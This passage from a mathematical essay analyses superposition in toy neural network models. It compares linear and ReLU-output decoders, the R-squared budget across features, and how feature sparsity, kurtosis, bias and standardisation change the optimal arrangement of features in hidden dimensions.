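The first example is a model of this size that behaves as one would expect of a linear model. With the features in order of importance, W^T W is an identity matrix in the block for the top five features and zero elsewhere. The bias is zero for the features that the model passes through and equals the expected value for each of the others. The derivation above gives exactly this M and b.

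For a summary of each model, they plot the length |W_i| of every feature's direction and colour it by how much the other features overlap it, measured as

Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The measure is zero if W_i is at right angles to all the others. If it is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate direction i as strongly as feature i itself. The linear model "always learns the top-m most important features", each with a dimension to itself. The ReLU-output model does the same on dense features but not on sparse ones. A larger run, with n = 80, m = 20 and I_i = 0.9^i, looked essentially like a rescaled version of the first.

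These plots agree with the theory, but they compare one linear model with ReLU-output models at many sparsity levels, so they do not directly test whether the linear solution stays the same as p changes. The derivation is better evidence for that claim.

The derivation also gives the amount of information that the linear model loses. If it stored nothing and always output the means, its loss would be v times the sum of all twenty importances. At the optimum, its loss is v times the sum of the last fifteen. The ratio is the share of the importance-weighted variance that the model leaves unexplained:

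(0.7⁵ − 0.7²⁰) / (1 − 0.7²⁰) ≈ 0.167.

The factor v cancels, so the best linear model leaves about 16.7% unexplained whether the features are active on every input or on one in a thousand. A sixth hidden dimension would reduce this to 11.7%. In the larger run, the best linear model leaves about 12.1% unexplained, again at every sparsity.

### Five equal features in a plane

In both runs, every feature has a different importance, so the ranking is clear. Elhage and colleagues also claim more generally, in the main text, that it is never worthwhile for a linear model to represent more features than it has dimensions. In a footnote, they add that superposition is never optimal in a linear model, and suggest proving this by setting the gradient to zero. Features of equal importance are a harder test of both claims, because they can't be ranked to choose which ones to drop.

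If a model has two hidden dimensions and five features with importance 1 and equal variance v, a natural way to treat the features alike is to point their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. With tied weights and directions of length 1, neighbouring features have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.309, and the other pairs have cos 144° ≈ −0.809. Each feature has two neighbours and two non-neighbours, so the interference on it is 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 1.5. The total loss for the five features is 7.5v.

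This loss is higher than the 5v that comes from storing nothing. It is also the lowest loss that five directions of length 1 can achieve in a plane. Shi and colleagues show that the interference among n such directions in m dimensions is at least n(n − m)/m. When n is more than twice m, this bound is larger than n, so a tied linear model that stores every feature at full length does worse than one that always outputs the means.

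The pentagon does much better if its directions are shorter. Let s be the squared length of each direction. The loss becomes

L = v(5(1 − s)² + 7.5s²),

which is smallest at s = 2/5. There, the feature-benefit term is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 and the interference term is 7.5 × 0.16 = 1.2, for a total of 3.

| Arrangement | Feature-benefit term | Interference term | Loss divided by v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, length 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
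| Nothing stored | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pentagon, squared length 2/5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

So the shrunken pentagon has the same loss as the model that stores two features and ignores the other three. A model with untied encoder and decoder weights could also reach this loss with encoder directions of length 1 and decoder directions of length 2/5.

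No arrangement has a loss below 3. As in the symmetric setting of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, storing features reduces the loss by v × trace(2M − M²) compared with always outputting the means. The trace is the sum of 2λ − λ², or 1 − (1 − λ)², over the eigenvalues λ of M, so each eigenvalue contributes at most 1, reaching 1 only when λ = 1. A tied M has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so the loss is at least (n − m)v. The unit-length pentagon has two eigenvalues of 5/2, which contribute −1.25 each, so its loss is 2.5 above that of storing nothing. Both eigenvalues of the shrunken pentagon are 1, so it reaches the minimum.

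When features are equally important, all orthogonal projections of rank m give the same loss, because each has m eigenvalues equal to 1. Setting the gradient to zero, as the footnote suggests, gives the condition W = W W^T W, which makes W^T W a projection but does not force the feature directions to be at right angles. The footnote is therefore slightly too strong in this case, because overlapping directions can be optimal. The claim in the main text is correct, since overlap never brings the loss below that of the best arrangement at right angles.

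A linear model trained on equal features from a random start will usually have overlapping directions, because the loss does not favour any projection over another. Elhage and colleagues observe this in the dense regime of a ReLU-output model with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, where the features have arbitrary directions. In a linear model this happens at every sparsity, so overlap does not show that sparsity has made overlap beneficial. Elhage and colleagues estimate how many features a model has learned by adding up the squared lengths of all the directions. This sum is the trace of W^T W, which is exactly m for every tied solution, overlapping or not.

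The tie ends as soon as the features differ in importance. If the five importances are 1.1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, their sum is still 5. Each feature in the shrunken pentagon has an error variance of 0.6v, so the weighted loss is still 3v. A model that stores only the feature with importance 1.1 and one with importance 1 has a loss of 2.9v.

### The R-squared budget

In both tied solutions, the five features' R-squared values add up to 2, the number of hidden dimensions. R-squared is the share of a feature's variance that the model explains. It is 0.4 for every feature in the shrunken pentagon, while the solution with two features at right angles gives 1 for those two and 0 for the other three.

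More generally, for uncorrelated features, the R-squared values of the best linear decoder add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. The proof takes four steps.

1. Subtract the mean of each feature and divide by its standard deviation, which gives z_i with mean 0 and variance 1. This does not change any R-squared.

2. Let r be the rank of W. From the m numbers in h, one can form r linear combinations g_1, …, g_r that are uncorrelated with each other, have mean 0 and variance 1, and contain everything that a linear decoder can use. Each is also a combination of the features, g_k = Σ_i a_ki z_i.

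3. Because the z_i are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the variance of g_k is Σ_i a_ki². This must equal 1. The correlation between g_k and z_i is a_ki.

4. Because the g_k are uncorrelated, the R-squared of the best linear prediction of feature i is the sum of its squared correlations with them, Σ_k a_ki². Adding this up over all features gives Σ_k Σ_i a_ki² = Σ_k 1 = r.

The proof doesn't use the activation probability or require the features to be independent or have equal variances. Any other linear decoder explains no more of each feature, so its R-squared values add up to at most r.

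Shi and colleagues compute the smallest case, in which two independent features have directions 1 and −1 in a single dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At every p, the best linear decoder reaches an R-squared of exactly 1/2 on each feature, for a total of 1.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, came close to this result from the geometric side. They define the capacity of a feature as

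C_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²,

the fraction of a dimension that the feature takes up. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name dimensionality, and had noticed that it seemed to add up to the number of dimensions when the features were packed efficiently. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, Scherlis and colleagues show that C_i is the squared correlation between feature i and its own tied reconstruction. They also prove that the capacities add up to at most m.

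The total can be less than m because the tied decoder is not always the best one for a given encoder. Scherlis and colleagues therefore give an alternative definition, whose values always add up to the rank of W. They suspected that it describes the best linear decoder, but had not checked. They were right, because for features of equal variance, their alternative capacity is the sum Σ_k a_ki² from step 4.

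Three features of equal variance with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have capacities of about 0.74, 0.61 and 0.5, which add up to 1.85. But the best linear decoder for the same directions has R-squared values of 0.82, 0.68 and 0.5, which add up to 2.

The budget gives a second proof of the top-m result, without the Eckart–Young theorem. With the best decoder, the loss is

L = Σ_i I_i v_i (1 − R_i²),

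where R_i² is the R-squared of feature i. Each R_i² lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most m. Raising the R-squared of a feature by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.1 × I_i v_i, however high or low it already is. The lowest loss therefore comes from an R-squared of 1 for the m features with the largest I_i v_i and 0 for the rest. Spreading the budget more widely means taking some of it away from a feature with a larger product and giving it to one with a smaller product. In the three-feature example with importances 1, 0.7 and 0.49, the best decoder for the overlapping directions has a loss of 0.649v. That is half the loss of the tied decoder, but still more than the 0.49v from dropping the third feature.

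The budget also limits how many features can be in linear superposition at a given accuracy. If every feature must reach an R-squared of at least 1 − ε, a linear decoder can recover at most m/(1 − ε) uncorrelated features from m dimensions, which is only slightly more than m when ε is small. With nine dimensions and ε = 0.1, the limit is ten features, however rare they are. Ten features of equal variance v can reach this limit if their directions point to the corners of a regular simplex, the nine-dimensional counterpart of a triangle or tetrahedron. Each then has an R-squared of exactly 0.9, so all ten meet the definition of linear superposition at this tolerance. Their total loss is 10 × 0.1v = v, the same as from storing nine of the features perfectly and dropping the tenth.

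## Why rare co-activation does not make interference cheaper without a nonlinearity

Under a linear decoder, one active feature is enough to cause interference, so the damage from overlap falls on about the same share of inputs as the benefit, p, and p cancels when one compares the two. Overlap seems nearly free if one assumes that damage occurs only when both features are active, which happens on a share p² of inputs.

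### Counting the errors

Put two independent features of equal importance on a single hidden axis, so that h = x_1 + x_2. Each feature is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise +1 or −1, with equal chances. It has mean 0 and variance p. The decoder multiplies h by the same number c for both outputs, and the errors are

e_1 = (1 − c)x_1 − c x_2 and e_2 = (1 − c)x_2 − c x_1.

With c = 1, when only feature 1 is active, the model gets output 1 right but makes an error of 1 on output 2. A model that did not store feature 1 would make an error of the same size on output 1, so storing the feature only moves the error from output 1 to output 2.

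The best choice is c = 1/2, which halves each error and spreads it over both outputs.

| Active features | Probability | Squared error, both outputs | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2p(1 − p) | 1/2 | p − p² |
| Both, same sign | p²/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, opposite signs | p²/2 | 2 | p² |

The total loss is p. A model that stores one feature perfectly and drops the other also has a loss of p, so sharing the axis does not reduce the loss at any sparsity.

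Inputs with one active feature account for a share 1 − p of this loss. At p = 0.01 that is 99%, so even if the two features were never active together, at least 99% of the loss would remain. Inputs with two active features have an average squared error of 1, twice the 1/2 for a single active feature, so two features that are active together add as much to a linear decoder's loss, on average, as they would on two separate inputs. This is because squaring e_1 produces a cross term, −2c(1 − c)x_1x_2, that is positive as often as it is negative.

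The same holds for features that are never negative, once the best bias has removed their means.

### Two decoders for the same pair

The two-feature example of Shi and colleagues also shows what changes with a nonlinear decoder. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the two directions are 1 and −1, so the hidden number is h = x_1 − x_2. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair antipodal.

The best linear decoder has an R-squared of 1/2 at every p, and it outputs p + h/2 for feature 1 and p − h/2 for feature 2. At p = 0.01, an input with only feature 1 active has h = 1, so the outputs are 0.51 and −0.49 when they should be 1 and 0. Inputs with exactly one active feature make up about 2% of the data and account for 96% of the loss, while inputs with both active account for 2% of the loss.

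The ReLU decoder outputs ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2. If only feature 1 is active, then h = 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only feature 2 is active, then h = −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. The empty input is also right. The only failure is on inputs with both features active, where h = 0 and both outputs are 0. This happens with probability p² and costs 1 on each output, so the total loss is 2p². Dividing the loss on one feature by its variance, p(1 − p), gives

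R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

| p | R-squared, best linear decoder | R-squared, ReLU decoder | Loss, best linear decoder | Loss, ReLU decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Both decoders take the same number h as input, computed from the same data with the same overlapping directions. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the linear loss falls about ninefold, only because the variance falls by that factor, while the ReLU loss falls a hundredfold.

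Whether the antipodal pair is better depends on the alternative. Shi and colleagues compare it with a model that stores feature 1 and outputs 0 for feature 2, which has a loss of p. The pair's loss of 2p² is lower than this if p < 1/2. But they also point out that outputting the mean of feature 2 is better than outputting 0. This reduces the alternative's loss to p(1 − p), so the pair has a lower loss only if p < 1/3. At p = 1/3, the ReLU decoder has an R-squared of 1/2 on each feature, so it explains as much total variance as storing one feature and dropping the other.

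The comparison at 1/3 is a little unfair to the pair, since only the alternative gets a bias. When h = 0, both features are active with probability

c = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²),

and c is then the best guess for each of them. For p below 1/2, the output ReLU((1 − c)h + c) equals 1 at h = 1, c at h = 0 and 0 at h = −1, which is the best possible answer in all three cases. A tied model can produce it with directions of squared length 1 − c and a bias of c. The loss is now below p(1 − p) for every p under 1/2. At p = 0.4, for example, it is 0.222, compared with 0.24 for dropping a feature and 0.32 for the pair without a bias. So the crossover returns to 1/2.

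This calculation also shows why a decoder has to be nonlinear to benefit from sparsity. The best reconstruction of x_1 from h, under squared error, is the average of x_1 over all inputs with that h. For rare features, this average is close to 0 at h = −1 and h = 0 and equal to 1 at h = 1, so its graph has a bend. Only a nonlinear decoder can match all three values, because a linear decoder's output is a straight line in h. If the two features were Gaussian instead, the average would also be a straight line in h, and no decoder could do better than the best linear one.

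Three features in a plane behave similarly. Shi and colleagues place their directions 120° apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active with strength t, the ReLU receives t, −t/2 and −t/2 and outputs t, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is exact at every strength.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for the red, green and blue parts of a colour. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point of the plane, so no decoder can tell them apart. If colours with three active parts are rare, dark red is the much better guess, and the ReLU decoder outputs it. The best linear decoder outputs about 0.22, −0.11 and −0.11, plus a bias that is the same for every colour.

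### Sorting the ReLU loss by the number of active features

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference between their two models by splitting the loss according to how many features are active. With p for the activation probability, this is

L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(n−2) L_2 + … + p^n L_n.

L_0 is the loss on the empty input, L_1 is the sum of the losses with each feature active alone, L_2 is the sum with each pair of features active together, and so on. Each loss is averaged over the strengths of the active features. When p is small, L_0 and L_1 dominate.

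The same expansion works for a linear model, and there it collapses. Take features whose active values average to zero, with no bias. The cross terms vanish, so the average loss on a set of active features is the sum of the losses that each would cause alone. Each feature is active on a share p of inputs, so the whole sum reduces to

L = p L_1.

All the interference is already in L_1, and the terms for two or more active features add nothing new.

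For the ReLU-output model, L_0 is Σ_i I_i ReLU(b_i)², which penalises positive biases. If the active feature has strength 1, the next term is

L_1 = Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)².

This loss has the same two parts as the linear loss, feature benefit and interference, except for the ReLU and the bias. In the linear model, a dot product of −0.5 adds as much loss as one of +0.5, because the loss squares it. In the ReLU-output model with zero bias, the −0.5 becomes 0, which is the right output for an inactive feature. Negative interference therefore adds no loss as long as only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues use this to explain why their trained models tend to have negative overlaps where possible.

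With the three directions 120° apart, all overlaps are negative and L_1 is zero. The loss then starts with the p² term. Suppose that the features are 0 or 1 and equally important. Two active features give outputs of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, with a squared error of 1/2, and there are three such pairs. Three active features give outputs of 0 and an error of 3. The loss is

1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³,

or about 0.00015 at p = 0.01. The best linear model has a loss of p(1 − p), or 0.0099, which is about 65 times as large. In the ReLU-output model, the damage really does need two active features, and the comparison of p with p² is correct.

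### What a negative bias adds

Five directions in a plane cannot all have negative dot products with each other. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring unit vectors have a dot product of 0.309, so each active feature adds a positive amount to two other outputs, and a ReLU passes positive numbers through.

A negative bias can push these leaks below zero, where the ReLU removes them. The bias also lowers the active feature's output, but longer directions can make up for that. If every active feature has strength 1, then with a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, the active feature produces 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, its neighbours receive 0.309 × 1.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two receive negative numbers. Five features then fit into two dimensions with no error on inputs with one active feature. In the best linear pentagon, the squared length is 2/5, because a linear model can reduce interference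 only by shrinking the directions.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the same steps geometrically for features that are 0 or 1. Multiplying by W^T W moves a sparse input slightly off the axes. A small negative bias then makes the unwanted entries negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, and a rescaling brings the remaining entries close to 1. The rescaling needs no extra layer, because a ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so multiplying W by √a and the bias by a multiplies every output by a.

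The bias works less well when strengths vary. With the values above, a feature with strength 0.5 comes out as 0.276, and one with strength below 0.309 comes out as 0. When strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, trained models have to trade leakage against this distortion. Elhage and colleagues report that their pentagon solutions at p = 0.05 have slightly negative biases and directions somewhat longer than 1.

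In another example from "Toy Models of Superposition", a ReLU-output model represents five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all features are dense, it stores the two most important at right angles. At p = 0.2 it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, which have only negative interference, and leaves out the fifth. At p = 0.1 it stores all five as a pentagon, which causes some positive interference. A linear model with the same importances would store only the two most important features, at right angles, at every p.

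### Where sharing starts to pay

To isolate the switch from one arrangement to another, Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU-output models with two features and one hidden dimension. The first feature had importance 1. They varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10 and the activation probability of both from 1 to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

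They compared the results with three candidate solutions: W = [1, 0], which drops the second feature, W = [0, 1], which drops the first, and the antipodal W = [1, −1]. The losses are easy to work out for strengths that are uniform between 0 and 1. When both features of the antipodal pair are active, each output is too small by the smaller of the two strengths. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, for instance, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and both errors are 0.3. The mean square of the smaller strength is 1/6. If the pair has no bias and a dropped feature gets its mean, the three losses are

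- I(p/3 − p²/4) for dropping the second feature,
- p/3 − p²/4 for dropping the first,
- (1 + I)p²/6 for the antipodal pair.

For I up to 1, the pair has the lowest loss if p < 4I/(2 + 5I). This threshold is 0.57 when the features are equally important and 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important as the first. By symmetry, it is also 0.16 at I = 10. For any ratio of importances, the pair has the lowest loss when p is small enough.

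At the threshold, the best W_2 jumps from 0 to −1, and the loss curves of the two solutions cross at different slopes. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, a physics term for a transition with a jump in the first derivative. They use "phase change" loosely for any discontinuous change, without implying a limit of infinite size. The trained models showed the same pattern as the calculation, and a similar one appeared for three features in two dimensions.

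The best linear solution also switches, from keeping one feature to keeping the other, but p does not affect where this happens. With the best linear decoder, the antipodal pair has a loss of (1 + I)/2 times the variance of a feature. This is at least as large as the loss from dropping the less important feature, and the two are equal only at I = 1. A map of the best linear solutions would therefore have one straight boundary, at equal importance, whatever the value of p.

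### Many features at once

With hundreds of features, each output receives small amounts of interference from many others. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, analyse this case for independent features with equal importance and equal p, using separate encoder and decoder weights. When n is large, the total interference on an output behaves like Gaussian noise. If the decoder passes each feature's own signal through at full strength, the variance of this noise is at least

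σ² = v(n/m − 1),

where v = p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of a feature. The noise is thus proportional to p when p is small, which is the part of the intuition that holds: rarer features do produce less interference on average. But a linear decoder leaves this noise on every output, including the large majority whose feature is inactive. The cost per feature is then of order p, the same as the cost of leaving the feature out.

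A ReLU with a negative bias removes most of the noise from the outputs of inactive features, leaving mainly the noise on active features, which are a fraction p of the total. The loss per feature is then pσ², or roughly p²n/m. The bias must be several standard deviations below zero to remove nearly all the noise, which adds a factor of about log(1/p). Cowsik and colleagues obtain this rate when p is much smaller than m/n. When p is much larger than m/n, the noise is too strong and the loss stays of order p. They also show that no other function applied separately to each output improves on p²n/m by more than logarithmic factors.

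Their trained models work this way. In one with 512 features and p = 0.045, each feature's weight to its own output was about 1.29 and the biases were all near −0.18. The weights are above 1 to compensate for the negative biases, as in the pentagon.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, turn this into a comparison for a single feature. Their model has tied weights, and active strengths are uniform between 0 and 2. Leaving a feature out costs about (4/3)p. If the model stores all features, each costs about

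(2/3) p² (n/m) log(1/p)

to leading order. Their main experiments use n = 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, so p = 0.005. At m = 1,000, the formula gives a cost of about 0.0009 for a stored feature, against 0.0066 for one left out. The best linear model would average about 0.0060 per feature, because it stores a tenth of them and drops the rest.

The loss from storing a feature falls as the width m grows, but the loss from omitting one does not, so narrow models should leave features out. Guo and colleagues found that in narrow models, some features had directions of appreciable length and the others had directions of almost zero length, even though all features were statistically identical. As the model widened, more features gained directions of appreciable length, until all of them had one at a critical width. This width grows roughly as pn log(1/p), so it depends much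 more on the number of active features than on the total number. The models in these experiments stored more than m features even below the critical width.

### Odd powers

A ReLU removes some single-feature interference entirely, while other nonlinearities only shrink it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove how much odd powers can help. Their decoder computes W^T W x and raises each entry to an odd power q, such as 3. If one feature is active with strength 1 and overlaps another by 0.1, the squared error on the other output is 0.1² = 0.01 with a linear decoder and (0.1³)² = 0.000001 with a cubic one.

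This interference still occurs on a share p of inputs, so its effect scales with p rather than p². The cubic decoder helps because each occurrence adds so much less loss that a model can use many more overlapping directions.

The theorem concerns the largest possible gain, defined as the reduction in loss compared with always answering zero. For a linear model, this gain is pμ_2 m, where μ_2 is the average square of an active feature. For a decoder of power q, it is at most a constant times p m^q and at least a constant times the smaller of p m^q and m p^(1/q). When p is below m^(−q), these bounds match up to a constant, so the gain is of order p m^q. With ten hidden dimensions and a cubic decoder, this applies when p is below 0.001. The gain then scales like 1,000p, compared with 10p for the linear model, up to constants the theorem does not specify.

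The exponent comes from a rank argument. The matrix W^T W has rank at most m, which limits the linear gain. Raising every entry to the power q can increase the rank to as much as m^q. In the limit of very rare features, the same kind of bound applies with this larger rank.

The result assumes tied weights, no bias, equal importance, and independent features that are all active with the same probability. Active values must come from one distribution that is symmetric about zero and has finite moments, so the result does not cover the toy-model data, where values are uniform between 0 and 1. The hidden dimension must be large enough, and n must exceed m^q.

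If the active values also have a smooth, single-peaked distribution similar to a Gaussian (technically, a strongly log-concave one), the gain is at most a constant times m for every p. At p = 1, a linear model already achieves a gain of this order, so for dense features of this kind, the power function can improve on the linear gain by at most a constant factor.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove the lower bound by constructing a suitable W from finite fields, and they doubt that gradient descent would find a W this structured. But in simulations with a cubic decoder, 6,000 features and 10 or 15 hidden dimensions, the numerically optimised gain appeared proportional to p when p was small. At larger p, the simulations did not show which bound is closer to the truth.

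### Squares and the kurtosis threshold

In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, the original intuition is literally true. The task is to compute a single number, Σ_i a_i x_i², where the coefficient a_i measures how much feature i matters. The model projects the features to m dimensions, squares each of the m results, adds them up and adds a bias. This amounts to

Σ_i Σ_j (W_i · W_j) x_i x_j + b.

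An overlap between features i and j does harm only through the product x_i x_j, which is zero unless both are active. With independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, all with the same distribution, the expected squared error at the best bias is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − a_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²,

where κ is the kurtosis. The first term is the error from representing features at the wrong strength, and the second is interference. In the linear model both terms have the same factor v, but here only the first term depends on κ. For features that are 0 or ±a, κ is 1/p, and the ratio of the two weights is (1 − p)/p to 2. Rarer features make interference relatively cheaper.

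At κ = 3, the value for a Gaussian, both weights are 2. Finding the best W then amounts to finding the rank-m matrix nearest to a diagonal one, as in the linear model, so the solution again stores the m features with the largest coefficients. Features share dimensions only when κ is above 3, and only if their coefficients lie between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ depends on m and on all the coefficients. Features above this range each get their own dimension, and those below it get no dimension. The range is empty at κ = 3 and widens as κ grows.

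For example, suppose a model has three dimensions for six features, five of which have coefficient 1. At κ = 3, the model ignores the sixth feature if its coefficient is below 1 and stores it fully if it is above 1. A feature that is active with probability p = 0.1, and uniform between −a and a when active, has κ = 18. At κ = 18, the sixth feature shares dimensions with the others for any coefficient between 0.18 and 2.1.

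Scherlis and colleagues also trained their own model and the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activation functions (the GeLU is a smooth variant of the ReLU). In all cases they saw a sharp jump between ignored and fully stored features at low kurtosis, and a region of sharing at high kurtosis.

However, the threshold of 3 applies only to the quadratic model. Features that are 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise have a kurtosis of only 1.76, yet storing two of them as an antipodal pair with a ReLU decoder gives a loss of 0.18, compared with 0.21 for storing one and dropping the other. The pair does better because these features are never negative and a ReLU responds differently to positive and negative numbers. Kurtosis does not measure whether a feature can be negative.

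## When changing the sparsity changes the means or variances

In the toy data, all features become rarer together, so the covariance matrix only shrinks by a common factor and the best linear model stays the same. In other cases, sparsity can change the best linear model even if the features are independent. It can do so through the variances when some features are active more often than others, as they are in most other data, and through the means when the model has no bias.

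### Features with different activation probabilities

Suppose a feature is active with probability p, and its active values have mean a and variance s². Its variance is then

p(a² + s²) − p²a².

Guo and colleagues derive this expression as the loss from leaving a feature out when the bias supplies its mean. The second term is negligible if p is small and zero if the active values average to zero. The variance of a rare feature is therefore roughly its frequency times its mean squared size when active, and a linear model ranks features by this product times importance.

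In one example, a model has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. The common feature is +1 or −1 on half of all inputs and otherwise zero, so its variance is 0.5. If the other feature is +1 or −1 on one input in a hundred and otherwise zero, its variance is 0.01 and the best model drops it. If its nonzero values are instead +10 and −10, its variance is 1 and the best model drops the common feature.

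This might look like a case where sparsity affects the trade-off between storing features and avoiding interference, but only the ranking changes. To check, let the two features share the hidden dimension equally, with each direction of squared length 1/2, while the large feature becomes rarer:

| p of the large feature | Its variance | Loss, storing only the large feature | Loss, sharing equally | Loss, storing only the common feature |
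|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

When any two features share one dimension, the loss lies between the losses from storing either feature alone. Here, the three losses are equal only at p = 0.005, where the features have equal variance. As p falls below 0.005, the best model switches from storing one feature to storing the other.

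A ReLU-output model responds differently from a linear one when a single feature's frequency changes. Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU-output models on five equally important features in two dimensions, all with p = 0.05, and then varied the frequency of one feature. When that feature became more frequent, the other directions in the pentagon moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. The pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out, only when that feature was rare enough. The best linear model would drop the rare feature as soon as its variance fell below that of the others.

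Making a feature rarer can also move it up the ranking. In the toy data, the variance p/3 − p²/4 is largest at p = 2/3, where it is 0.111. A feature that is active on half of all inputs has a variance of 0.104, compared with 0.083 for one that is always active, because it varies in whether it is present as well as in strength. Any toy feature with p between 1/3 and 1 has a higher variance than one with p = 1, so a linear model with equal importances would store the rarer feature first.

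For rarer features with the same distribution of active values, the ranking is simply by frequency. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this case with active values uniform between 0 and 2 and frequencies that fall as a power of rank, p_i ∝ 1/i^α. Their model has a ReLU, but they could discourage superposition by training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. The models then stored mostly the most frequent features, and the loss was close to

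(4/3) × (the sum of p_i over the dropped features),

where 4/3 is the mean square of an active value. This formula assumes that the model outputs zero for a dropped feature. With the mean as the output, each feature costs p_i² less, a saving of under 1% at p_i = 0.01.

The best linear model keeps the same features, so the formula also describes how its loss depends on its width. If α is above 1 and n is much larger than m, the sum over the dropped features falls roughly as m^(1−α). Doubling the width then reduces the loss by about 50% when α = 2 and about 29% when α = 1.5. So the frequencies of the features can determine how quickly a linear model improves with width, even though they don't make it useful for the model to overlap features.

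### Standardising the features

Subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, called standardising, removes the effect of unequal frequencies. Statisticians often do this before PCA because the variables may have different units. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) explains that PCA depends on these units and that standardising replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix. For uncorrelated features, the correlation matrix is the identity, whatever their activation probabilities.

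In the example above, standardising rescales the common feature to ±1.41 on half of all inputs and leaves the rare one at ±10 on one in a hundred. Both now have variance 1, so a linear model with one hidden dimension has a loss of 1 whether it stores the first, the second or an equal mixture. Standardising has the same effect on the solution as keeping the original features and setting each importance I_i to 1/v_i, so that every product I_i v_i equals 1.

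Standardising leaves the features just as sparse, with kurtosis still 2 for the common feature and 100 for the rare one. If rarity itself reduced a linear model's loss from overlap, the rare feature would still have an advantage after standardising, but it has none. Standardising is therefore a useful control in experiments on linear models, because any effect of unequal frequencies that disappears with it was due to variance.

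Whether to standardise depends on which errors matter. Without standardisation, the model uses its capacity on the features that contribute most to the total squared error. Standardising gives equal weight to the same share of each feature's variance, so a small feature that is almost never active counts as much as a large common one.

### A linear model without a bias

Without a bias, a linear model must use its hidden dimensions to reconstruct the means. Its loss depends on the second-moment matrix C + μμ^T, whose entries are the averages of x_i x_j. Independent features have zero covariance, but if their means are not zero, this matrix still has nonzero off-diagonal entries. A bias-free linear model therefore treats them much like correlated features.

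For the toy data, the diagonal entries are p/3 and all the others are p²/4. With equal importances, the best bias-free model projects onto the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. The first of these gives every feature the same weight, so it measures the average of all features. Its eigenvalue is

p/3 + (n − 1)p²/4,

and every direction at right angles to it has the eigenvalue p/3 − p²/4, the ordinary variance.

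| n | p | Eigenvalue of the average | Other eigenvalues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.583 | 0.0833 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.00336 | 0.00331 | 1.015 |
| 20 | 1 | 5.08 | 0.0833 | 61 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.00381 | 0.00331 | 1.15 |

When 20 features are always active, their average stays close to 0.5, so a hidden dimension that represents this average is nearly constant and can replace the missing bias. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) describes the same effect in a regression method, where, without centring, the mean level dominates the first principal component instead of the variation around it.

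The ratio in the table is 1 + 3np/(4 − 3p). For small p, it depends mainly on np, the average number of active features per input, so a small p alone does not make the means unimportant. With 10,000 features and p = 0.005, each feature is zero on 99.5% of inputs, but 50 are active on average, and the leading eigenvalue is still about 39 times each of the others.

Ignoring the average increases a bias-free model's loss by an amount that depends on p. Suppose the model has n = 20 equally important features and m = 5 dimensions. If it ignores the average, storing five features at right angles and outputting zero for the rest, its loss is 15 × p/3. If it uses one dimension for the average and the other four for any directions at right angles to it, its loss is 15 × (p/3 − p²/4). The first loss is four times the second at p = 1 (5 instead of 1.25) but less than 1% larger at p = 0.01.

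The lower of these two losses is also the lowest that a model with a bias can reach. When importances and variances are equal, such a model reaches it with any projection of rank m, including those that preserve the average. For these projections, the best bias (I − M)μ is zero, so leaving it out doesn't change the loss. Without a bias, only these projections reach the lowest loss.

### When the solution depends on sparsity

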